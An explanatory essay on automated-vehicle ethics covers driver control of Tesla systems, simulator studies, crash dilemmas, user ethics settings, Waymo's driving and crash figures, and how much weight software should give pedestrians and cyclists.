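The researchers took their criteria for testing the tracing condition from Tesla's instructions, which require drivers to keep both hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. Thirty-nine interviewees talked about driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 talked about using one. Nineteen agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, including one who expected to "lose in court" if he blamed Autopilot.

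Drivers accepted responsibility but did not always stay ready to act. Many watched FSD Beta closely, especially in towns, but relaxed when Autopilot was driving on a motorway. One rested his hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car prompted him. Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully meets the requirements for meaningful human control.

Comfort seems to make drivers less ready to intervene. They valued lane keeping because they no longer had to think about it, but thinking about it less left them less prepared to correct it. In the propositions accompanying his dissertation, Suryana maintains that human operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a Level 2 car cannot give its driver both a restful journey and a fair chance of stepping in at the right moment. A company that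 advertises a restful journey but blames drivers who fail to step in is asking for something many people cannot do.

The researchers recruited drivers through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals, and Tesla had selected FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so these drivers were probably keener and more careful than most. The numbers count only people who brought something up, so the other 60 may also have kept both hands on the wheel. The researchers had no vehicle records to compare with the drivers' accounts, and no second person checked the coding.

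The study also covered only drivers and Tesla, and only their expectations about safety, so it cannot show whether the cars responded to cyclists or to a driver's wish to be on time. It used Tesla's instructions as its test of tracing, so the test rests on the company's view that the driver is the person who should answer for the car.

### Feeling in control and being in control

A driving simulator can record the vehicle data that the interviews lacked. In chapter 7 of his dissertation, Suryana describes a simulator experiment he ran with George and other colleagues. The 24 participants were students and researchers in Delft, aged 23 to 36. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way rural road, where participants had to steer round slower traffic and avoid oncoming vehicles.

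Each participant drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four in each of two modes. Under "traded control", either the software or the driver steers, and a firm push on the wheel switches the software off for a second. Under "haptic shared control", both steer at once, and the driver feels the software's steering as a force in the wheel. On every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider. Participants then rated seven statements from 1 to 10.

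Shared control scored higher on most measures. Its estimated advantage was 1.0 points for having sufficient control, 0.9 for understanding the car, 0.8 for working together with it and 1.2 for feeling safe. Drivers also reacted sooner and used less force on the wheel with shared control. The modes differed by 0.4 points on whether drivers felt the car understood them and by 0.3 on whether they felt responsible, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

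The researchers predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive, but found support for only one. The harder the driver and the software pushed against each other at the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This makes drivers' claim to be understood somewhat more concrete, since engineers can measure and reduce that conflict.

Contrary to both predictions, participants who took over more often, or who departed further from the software's path, did not reliably feel more responsible. A wider search of the data found a few other links, but with 63 comparisons in each mode, about three would normally look significant by chance, and exactly three did under shared control. Suryana concludes that nobody can reliably infer responsibility from the vehicle's records alone. In their written answers, participants connected responsibility with the traffic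 and their trust in the car. Some felt more responsible while overtaking, or because they distrusted the software, and less responsible on a straight, quiet road.

After a real crash, the records may show when the driver pushed the wheel but not whether he thought he was in charge. He may be answerable either way, but a court that wants to know whether he understood his role would need other evidence, such as what the company had told him.

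Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who reacted later tended to report having more control. This result is statistically significant under some of the chapter's thresholds but not others, so it may not hold up. If it does, a car could make drivers feel in charge without improving their chances of avoiding the motorcyclist. Drivers can reasonably ask for the time and the means to correct the car.

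The experiment probably makes both modes look better than they would in everyday use. The researchers had warned participants that the automation could fail, and it did so on every drive, whereas a commuter on his hundredth uneventful trip has learned to expect it to work. The human was also always right and the software always wrong, so the results are little help in deciding who should prevail when the car has seen a motorcyclist and the driver has not.

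### When nobody on board can drive

A robotaxi passenger is not responsible for the driving, so the argument for a driver's claim to the controls does not apply to him. He has a stronger claim to safety against the company than a driver does, because he cannot brake or swerve and depends entirely on its software. He also needs some things that a driver already has and that burden other people very little, such as a way to end the ride and get out where it is safe, and a person to speak to when the car does something he does not understand.

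A passenger in an automated vehicle is entitled to a comfortable journey by a sensible route, as in a taxi, but has no standing to decide that the car should take a risk. A commuter who takes the wheel and crosses the solid lines may be fined and has to answer for a collision. A passenger who could make the car do the same by pressing a "hurry" button would get the benefit and, unless the law changed, hardly any of the blame. That is a reason to give passengers less influence than drivers over how close the car goes to a cyclist, even though passengers' meetings matter just as much.

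### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The best-known evidence about what occupants want comes from crash dilemmas. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reported six online surveys with a total of 1,928 participants. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%.

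People who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people were less keen to own one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying an automated vehicle was 59 if it was unregulated and 21 if the government required it to make this sacrifice. Participants wanted other people to ride in such cars but preferred a car that protected its passengers when choosing for themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned that regulation could therefore slow the adoption of a safer technology and cause more deaths than it prevented.

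Later studies found the same reluctance but more varied preferences. In *Personal Ethical Settings for Driverless Cars and the Utility Paradox*, Takaguchi and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in Britain and Japan. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a compulsory ethical setting than one that let them choose. Most British respondents wanted a car that would save the most lives or their own families, but the Japanese respondents preferred one that would save pedestrians. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked some participants to imagine an equal chance of being anyone in the car or on the road. Those participants were more willing than the others to approve of the car that saved the greater number.

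Survey respondents described what they would do in situations that almost none of them will face, and none of them had to spend money. Even if their answers are accurate, policymakers can learn more from them about demand than about what occupants may legitimately claim. Someone who thinks a rule is right for everyone else but wants an exemption because he is the one in the car has not justified the exemption. But if a government ignores such preferences, fewer people may use the cars.

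### Should the user choose?

Car companies could let each user decide. Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, defended a version of this idea in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2014). In his example, a child falls in front of a car that is about to enter a narrow tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argued that designers who settle this in advance take a deeply personal decision away from the passenger, and he compared them to doctors who override a patient's wishes about an implanted defibrillator. In a small online poll about the tunnel, 44% of respondents said that the passenger should decide, 33% said lawmakers and 12% said the designers or manufacturers.

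The comparison with medical patients supports letting a passenger risk his own life. If he would rather hit the wall than the child, it is hard to see why a designer should stop him. The comparison gives little support to a passenger who would rather hit the child, because a patient who refuses treatment does not endanger a stranger.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, made a legal argument for a dial that lets passengers set a car's ethics anywhere from altruism through impartiality to egoism. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to save their own life in an emergency. A programmer who decides months earlier, and in no danger, that a car will protect its customers at a stranger's expense may have no such excuse. With a dial, the passenger whose life is at stake would make the decision and could be held accountable for it.

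In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, which first appeared online in 2016, Gogoll and Müller had already argued that letting users choose their car's ethics setting would trap them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off when all of them do. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a selfish setting lowers the user's own yearly risk of death by one in a million and raises other people's combined risk by three in a million. Each user benefits from choosing it, whatever the others do. But if everybody chooses it, each user also bears, on average, an added risk of three in a million from the others, so their own risk rises by two in a million overall. Even people who would rather be considerate may choose the selfish setting so that others do not exploit them. A compulsory setting that minimises total harm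 would then be in every user's interest.

This argument depends on a selfish setting harming others more than it helps the user. If it added only as much risk to others as it removed from the user, it would be unfair to whoever received that risk, but users as a group would lose nothing. The argument also assumes that most people would choose selfishly, which the Japanese answers in the survey by Takaguchi and colleagues put in some doubt. And the bargain covers only users. A cyclist who never rides in such a car has a stronger objection than any user, because she bears her share of the added risk and cannot gain from a selfish setting of her own.

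None of this is an objection to settings whose drawbacks fall mainly on the person who chooses them. A commuter may ask for gentler acceleration, a scenic route or a wider gap when the car passes bicycles, as long as he doesn't hold up the traffic behind him. The objection is to settings that also let him put other people at greater risk, such as by passing bicycles more closely.

### "If you are running late"

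Tesla already sells something close to a hurry button. Users of FSD, which in its Supervised version is still a Level 2 system, can choose among driving profiles, the slowest of which is called Sloth. In October 2025 the company brought back a profile named Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to release notes quoted by the electric vehicle news site Electrek. MotorBiscuit reported that Tesla reposted a user's comment that this was the mode to choose "if you are running late".

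NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, asked Tesla for information after drivers said the profile could exceed speed limits. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2025), the agency said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

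This is nominally what Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor wanted, since the user makes the choice and is responsible for it. But a user who chooses "more frequent lane changes" does not learn from that description how much room the car will leave when it changes lanes. He is responsible for the manoeuvre, although the company set that distance and he has not seen it, so he lacks part of the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

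Gogoll and Müller's argument only partly fits this case. A driver who speeds endangers himself as well as others, so he is not just shifting risk from himself to them. But he does gain time while other people bear part of the added danger, and if every car wove through traffic looking for a faster lane, most would soon gain nothing.

European regulators approve vehicles before companies can sell them, while American manufacturers certify their own. Electrek (2026) reported the Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised in April. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, stresses that the European and American versions are not directly comparable. InsideEVs' *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* reports that the European version has settings for a maximum speed and an offset to it, instead of the range from Sloth to Mad Max.

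In *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, Tesla asked for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. It examined 708 samples of European driving in which the system had gone over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. This shows that the car fitted in with other motorists, who were often speeding themselves, but it does not measure how the extra speed affected pedestrians or cyclists.

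Waymo's passengers cannot set the car's driving style themselves, but the company has changed it for them. Its product director, Chris Ludwick, told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". One regular rider, who used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown, liked the change, though she sometimes thought the car went very close to others. A pedestrian was less pleased when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crossing.

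Ludwick justified assertive driving by saying that passive cars disrupt traffic. Concern for the people behind the car is a better reason for assertiveness than the passenger's hurry. He said the cars now cross a double yellow line to go round a delivery truck stopped in the lane, because they should not obstruct traffic either. A stopped truck may block the road until it is unloaded. A cyclist keeps moving, takes longer to pass and can be injured if the car passes too closely, so permission to go round the truck does not extend to passing a cyclist.

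Neither the pedestrian on the crossing nor the passenger in the car had any part in the decision. A regulator also cannot rely on a human driver when everyone on board is a passenger. NHTSA faces that problem with Tesla's taxis. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that the agency was reviewing a petition about a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles. If the claims of speeding are true, a child outside the school bears the danger, and the passenger who arrives a little sooner may never have asked to.

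## Should pedestrians and cyclists count for more?

A car has to account for a cyclist's safety because it puts her in danger. How much her safety should count compared with that of the people inside is a separate question. People who want automated vehicles to "protect vulnerable road users" may be asking for any of three things.

The least demanding view is that the software should count pedestrians and cyclists at all, which means detecting them, predicting where they will go and treating hitting them as something to avoid. If they are to have equal weight, designers must also treat an injury to a cyclist as being as bad as the same injury to a passenger. Giving them extra weight means treating the cyclist's injury as worse.

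In a hypothetical case, a car can either stay on course, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a cyclist, or swerve, with some chance of killing its passenger. Under equal weight, it swerves only if the passenger's risk is below one in a million. If its designers count the cyclist's death as twice as bad as the passenger's, it swerves whenever the passenger's risk is below two in a million. Over many such cases, the car could kill nearly two passengers for every cyclist it saved. Anyone who supports extra weight in this strict sense has to justify those extra passenger deaths.

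Most of what cyclists want can be justified without giving their interests extra weight. Waiting behind a bicycle may delay a commuter by some minutes, but a close pass could kill the cyclist, so weighing their interests equally is enough to rule it out. Much of what sounds like special treatment is a way of providing equal protection. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission held that vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users.

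### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. An Uber test car hit and killed her. Its automated system was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its label for her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing. When it detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited another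 second because Uber had wanted to prevent needless emergency braking. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The investigators put most of the blame on the supervising employee, who had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's oversight, and listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as a contributing factor.

Giving more weight to pedestrians' lives would not have helped her during most of those 5.6 seconds. A planner multiplies the weight on an injury by its probability, so if the software predicts that nobody will be in the car's path, the product is zero whatever the weight. Designers therefore have to check whom their software can recognise as a person about to cross before they argue about how much that person counts. People cross away from marked crossings every day, and in many places this is legal.

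### What a collision does to each side

The most familiar argument for favouring pedestrians and cyclists is about injury:

1. When a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the person outside usually suffers far worse injuries than anyone inside.
2. Designers should give more protection to the people whom a collision would injure more.
3. They should therefore protect pedestrians and cyclists more than occupants.

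Plenty of evidence supports the opening premise. In 2011, Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, used crash records from the 1990s to estimate how a pedestrian's risk rises with the car's speed at impact.

| Average risk to the pedestrian | Impact speed for severe injury | Impact speed for death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 mph (26 km/h) | 23 mph (37 km/h) |
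| 25% | 23 mph (37 km/h) | 32 mph (51 km/h) |
| 50% | 31 mph (50 km/h) | 42 mph (68 km/h) |
| 75% | 39 mph (63 km/h) | 50 mph (80 km/h) |
| 90% | 46 mph (74 km/h) | 58 mph (93 km/h) |

The people in a car that hits a pedestrian at these speeds usually walk away.

The argument is sound, but it supports giving every death equal weight. A planner that does this already favours the cyclist, because she is much more likely to die in a collision. If designers also double the weight of her death because she is more likely to die, they count the same fact twice.

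Occupants can be vulnerable too, which makes the category of "vulnerable road users" look crude. A car that swerves into a tree at 60 km/h may kill its passenger, and hard braking that annoys a healthy commuter could injure a frail woman of 85. If severity is what matters, the software should base its decisions on the expected injury, whoever suffers it. In practice, the software has very little information about passengers' health, and in an ordinary collision in town the pedestrian or cyclist is nearly always the one who gets hurt. Giving pedestrians and cyclists more weight is therefore a reasonable default, but designers should drop it when the alternative to hitting a cyclist is hitting a tree or a lorry.

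### Consent, benefit and contract

Other arguments concern who ought to bear a risk of a given size, so they could justify extra weight in the strict sense. One appeals to consent:

1. It is worse to impose a risk on someone who has not agreed to it than on someone who has.
2. A passenger agrees to the risks of an automated vehicle by getting in, while the cyclist agrees to nothing.
3. If the same risk must fall on one of them, it should fall on the passenger.

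Passengers do not always give informed consent to the risk. Few people check a taxi company's crash record before a ride, and a child in the back seat has agreed to nothing. Still, most adults can refuse a driverless taxi more easily than a cyclist can avoid every driverless car in her city.

The argument also covers more people than its supporters usually intend. An oncoming motorist hasn't agreed to the automated car's risks either, so consent separates the people inside the car from everyone outside it. The argument singles out pedestrians and cyclists only when combined with the evidence on injuries.

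A road system could not work if everyone had to consent individually to the risks others impose on them. In 2003, the philosopher Hansson proposed an alternative. He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Motorists, for example, endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive.

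Hansson's test can be met without the cyclist's consent, but the system must leave her better off and share its dangers fairly. A company could meet one of these requirements without the other. Suppose its cars hit fewer cyclists than human drivers do, but still pass them more closely than necessary to save customers a few seconds. The cyclist would be better off, but she would bear an avoidable risk for someone else's convenience.

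According to the argument from benefit, people who gain from a risky activity should bear its risks, and only the passenger benefits from the journey. But whether a cyclist also benefits depends on how the cars drive. If they replace drunk and distracted drivers, she may gain more than the passenger, who could have taken an ordinary taxi. That gain comes from replacing bad drivers, so it would be just as large if the cars also gave her more room.

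The last argument starts from the passenger's contract with the company:

1. Passengers pay the company, and can complain to it or take their custom elsewhere.
2. Cyclists and pedestrians have no such relationship with it.
3. A company that wants to keep its customers will therefore tend to favour them over people outside.
4. A rule that gave people outside extra weight would correct this tendency.

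Commercial pressure can also work in pedestrians' favour. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), two crashes damaged public confidence and shut down whole programmes. One was the death in Tempe. In the other, a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Such cases give companies a strong reason to avoid running people over, but much less reason to worry about a close pass that frightens a cyclist and never reaches the news. A correction would be most useful for incidents of that second kind.

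Giving pedestrians and cyclists extra weight may be compatible with equal respect for persons, because respecting people equally does not always mean being indifferent about who gets hurt. A man carrying a ladder through a crowd should let it bruise his own knuckles before a stranger's, even though both matter equally, because he brought the ladder. Similarly, the passenger's life matters as much as the cyclist's, but the passenger brought the car. This is a good reason to favour the cyclist when the risks are equal, and perhaps when they are nearly equal. It does not obviously justify letting two passengers die to save one cyclist. It is also a weaker reason when the passenger is in a robotaxi, since they hired the vehicle but have no say in how it drives.

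Pedestrians sometimes step out without looking, and it can seem unfair for a passenger to bear a risk because of someone else's carelessness. This is a fair reply to the argument from consent, since a person who walks into the road on purpose has in a sense accepted the risk. Her choice may cancel her extra weight, but it gives no reason to count her for less than the passenger. A car with a second to react also can't distinguish a careless adult from one who has stumbled or is confused. Courts can consider fault afterwards, when there is more time to establish it.

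### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

A different worry is that cars that reliably give way will make little progress. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study what happens when a pedestrian and a car both want to go first. It starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets today pedestrians lose, even where they have the right of way, because they would suffer far more in a collision and a few drivers are drunk or inattentive. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball compared two versions of the game and found that the pedestrian gave way to a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car.

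To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose crossing now saves a pedestrian ten seconds, and she would give up ten million seconds, or about four months, to avoid a collision. She gains by stepping out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. She would therefore wait if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop. But if an automated car fails only once in ten million times, she and everyone else who knows this would step out.

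In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines city streets in 2050, when automated vehicles are the norm. Pedestrians cross Manhattan's streets wherever they like, cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and cars move slowly. City planners could respond by putting fences along the pavement and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could accept that people will walk and cycle more and design streets for them.

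Pedestrians would have the upper hand over any car that reliably avoids killing them, even one that gives their lives no more weight than its passenger's. Such a car must brake when a pedestrian steps out, since its passenger loses only a few seconds. The pedestrians' advantage is often taken as a reason not to favour them too much, but it does not depend on giving them extra weight. It is also unclear whether this outcome is bad, since pedestrians now give way partly out of fear, even where the law gives them priority.

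Researchers have tested parts of the prediction. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and convoys of automated trucks, summarises an Australian survey from 2022 in which Zhao and colleagues asked 493 people about crossing in risky situations. Respondents were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and thought it less risky. That fits the model, though the survey recorded people's stated willingness to cross rather than their behaviour on the road.

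People were more cautious in the experiment reported in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), where they pressed a button to start crossing as a car approached. When the car gave way, more than 90% of participants crossed in front of it only once it had stopped or nearly stopped. When it did not give way, 92% waited for it to pass. Unlike the pedestrians in the model, however, the participants could not know in advance what the car would do.

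In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) used a real, small automated car with one person on board. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. While the car and pedestrian were on course to meet, the car's software chose between full and half speed every half-second. It became more likely to choose half speed as the pedestrian came closer, but there was always some chance of it choosing full speed, so that pedestrians could not count on the car giving way. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these conflicts and the car in 43%.

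For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the volunteers had to take tiny steps, so a collision could do little harm. The volunteers behaved as if a collision or near-touch were only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that they were protecting their personal space as well as avoiding a collision.

Because the car did not always yield, the experiment tested a remedy for Millard-Ball's problem more than it tested his prediction. The best evidence for the prediction was unplanned. The operator on board had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian admitted to testing the operator on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without someone there to stop the car.

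The remedy is hard to justify on a public street. Soni and Fox argue that a car can make people give way without threatening a serious collision, because a very small risk, or the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close, may be enough. A company that adopted this approach would be deliberately frightening people who never agreed to this, including some who cannot see the car well enough to understand the threat.

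Cars on real streets don't always yield either. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that failed to stop for him at a marked crossing near his home in San Francisco. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. A company whose customers dislike waiting can make its cars less cautious. Pedestrians then lose some of the advantage Millard-Ball expected them to gain when he assumed that companies would keep their cars cautious.

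### What the crash figures show

Despite their pushy driving, Waymo's cars appear to injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. The company's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
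|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

An earlier Waymo analysis, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted for publication, found reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists over 56.7 million miles.

Waymo counts every reported-injury crash involving its own cars, whoever was at fault, because federal rules require it to report them. For human drivers, it starts from police records, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the total to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This last adjustment favours Waymo only slightly. Without it, the expected numbers fall to about 63 pedestrian and 44 cyclist crashes, and the reductions are still 89% and 80%.

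The counts are small, but Waymo's cars would still be well ahead if bad luck doubled their numbers. Other limits matter more. The benchmark is the average driver, which is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft principles. Waymo adjusts for place but not for time of day, and its cars have driven too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths alone. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so the table would omit a cyclist who swerved away from a Waymo and fell.

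Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked Waymo's record in a different way. They read written accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The judgements are subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree. The 68% figure covers all kinds of crashes, not just those involving pedestrians or cyclists.

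The advantage also varied by city. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to quote one percentage for every city.

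An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without causing it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August in which another car struck the man before he hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the company probably could not have prevented most of them.

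The record is good evidence that cyclists and pedestrians in these cities are safer around a Waymo than around an average driver, which partly meets Hansson's condition that the risk work to their advantage. It does not show how Waymo's software weighs a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time. An automated car could hit fewer cyclists simply because it has no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone, and still give cyclists less room than it should.

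Injury counts also leave out near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In September, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a two-year-old had fallen on a San Francisco crossing and a Waymo had stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Her father thought the car had nearly run her over, but Waymo said it would not have hit her. Both may be right, because a car that will stop in time can still terrify the people in front of it.

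### Safety and comfort

Automated cars could widen this gap between danger and fear. A car that measures distances to the centimetre might pass cyclists with 60 centimetres to spare and almost never touch one. But a cyclist doesn't know how precise the car is. She feels the rush of air, hears the tyres, and has to hold her line in case the next car is less precise.

The research that Suryana and colleagues cite for their comfort score links both close passing and prolonged close following to stress. In 2017, Carlos Llorca and colleagues published measurements of nearly 3,000 overtakes by human drivers, recorded from instrumented bicycles on rural roads in Spain. The riders' sense of risk depended more on the combination of clearance, speed and vehicle type than on clearance alone. A fixed passing distance of 1.5 metres may therefore feel acceptable at 30 km/h but frightening at 80 km/h.

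There is less research on cars following cyclists than on cars passing them. A cyclist may find it easier to ignore one car waiting behind than a queue of impatient drivers. Until researchers have asked cyclists whether they dislike being followed, a company should not use that supposed dislike to excuse a manoeuvre that its passengers want anyway.

The case for favouring cyclists is weaker for comfort than for safety. A collision harms a cyclist far more than a car passenger, but a few minutes of unease for the cyclist are not obviously worse than a few minutes of frustration for the passenger. Discomfort of the same intensity seems to deserve equal weight. Fear deserves more attention when it changes what people do, because a startled cyclist may wobble towards the car, and someone who has had several bad frights may stop cycling.

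### Differences between pedestrians and cyclists

All these arguments treat pedestrians and cyclists as one group, but a rule that suits some of them may endanger others. Tefft found that a 70-year-old pedestrian hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. An automated vehicle whose planner relies on average injury risks will therefore approach crossings too fast on a street with many older residents.

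Children are small, harder to see behind parked cars and more likely to change direction suddenly. In January, Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that federal regulators had opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child as she ran. Most of the arguments about consent and carelessness also don't apply to children, since nobody expects a six-year-old to have weighed the risks. Designers can make the car slow down wherever children are likely to appear, even when its sensors detect none.

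Disabled people may be unable to exchange the signals that crossing the road depends on. A blind pedestrian can't see a car begin to slow, and an electric car makes little noise. A wheelchair user sits lower than most people stand and may need longer to cross. To treat pedestrians equally, a car has to wait until they have finished crossing, because creeping forward to hurry them along treats them as if they could all see it and move faster.

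Cyclists differ mostly in speed. In 2015, Rachel Aldred and Sian Crosweller reported on ride diaries from more than 1,500 people in Britain. Those who rode at less than 8 mph had about three times as many near misses per mile as those who rode at more than 12 mph. Slow riders are also the ones people in cars most want to pass. Passing a fast rider takes more time and distance. If the car travels at 30 km/h and the bicycle at 25, the car needs 18 seconds and 150 metres to gain the 25 metres for a pass, three times as much as with a bicycle at 15 km/h. Staying behind the faster bicycle adds only 24 seconds per kilometre to the trip, so even a commuter with an important meeting has little reason to want the car to pass.

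Fast cyclists can also injure people on foot. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room may crowd a pedestrian walking along the far edge of the road. Both are vulnerable road users, so giving the whole group extra weight does not settle which of them the car should favor. The car has to compare how likely each is to be hurt, and how badly.

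## Turning three parties' reasons into numbers

A planner chooses between trajectories by comparing numbers, so a party's reason can influence the choice only if it is expressed as a number. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues built two models that do this for the car behind the cyclist. One is a supervisor, software that monitors the car as it drives and triggers a new plan when any party's score falls too low. The other is a trajectory score, used to rank possible paths before the car takes one.

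*A Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* presented the supervisor at a robotics conference, and *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* presented the trajectory score at another. Chapters 3 and 4 of Suryana's 2026 dissertation revise both papers, but some errors remain.

### How each score works

Both models give each party a reason score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the car's behaviour satisfies that party completely.

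The policymaker's score depends only on the car's sideways position on the road. It is 1 while the car is on its own side of the centre line and e^(−0.2d) when the car is d metres over the line. Each additional metre cuts the remaining score by about 18%.

The driver's score depends on how long the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist. It stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds, then falls by 18% with each further second. If the car moves more than 12 metres away, the score returns to 1, but the time already counted remains, so the score is low again as soon as the car comes back.

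The cyclist's score is a distance part multiplied by a time part. The distance part is 1 when the car is more than 8 metres away, and falls by 18% with each metre closer. The time part works like the driver's clock, but runs only when the car is within 8 metres and allows only 5 seconds. A car that has been 3 metres behind her for 10 seconds gets 0.37 on each part, or 0.14 altogether.

The supervisor paper has a sign error in the distance part of the formula, subtracting the 8-metre threshold from the distance instead of the distance from the threshold. As printed, the formula would give a car three metres away a score of 2.72 on a scale that ends at 1, and the cyclist's score would rise as the car came closer. The trajectory paper and chapter 4 of the dissertation have the correct formula, but chapter 3 repeats the error. It was probably a misprint, because the cyclist's score in the supervisor's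 simulation falls during the pass, as it should. All calculations below use the corrected formula.

The driver's score is meant to represent arriving as soon as possible, but Suryana and colleagues model it as impatience. In Veluwenkamp's terms, impatience is closer to a motivating reason than a normative one. The formula doesn't include the commuter's meeting, so his score would be the same if the meeting were cancelled.

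### Where the thresholds come from

Suryana and colleagues say they based the distances and times on empirical studies of cyclists and drivers, and they cite two. *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist* (Oskina, Farah and colleagues, 2023), which they cite for cyclists, reports a field test on a closed street at the Delft campus. Twenty-five experienced cyclists each made several 200-metre rides with a car behind them. On some rides the car only followed, and on others it followed for 20 seconds and then passed at a distance of either 1.5 or 3.5 metres. Before each ride, the researchers told participants either that the car was driving itself or that a person was driving it, but a person always drove.

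The car always followed at three metres, so the test could not show that cyclists start to mind at eight metres. It also did not measure how many seconds of following they tolerate. Towards the end of rides with long following, however, cyclists sped up and looked over their shoulders, which made them lose balance and ride closer to the kerb.

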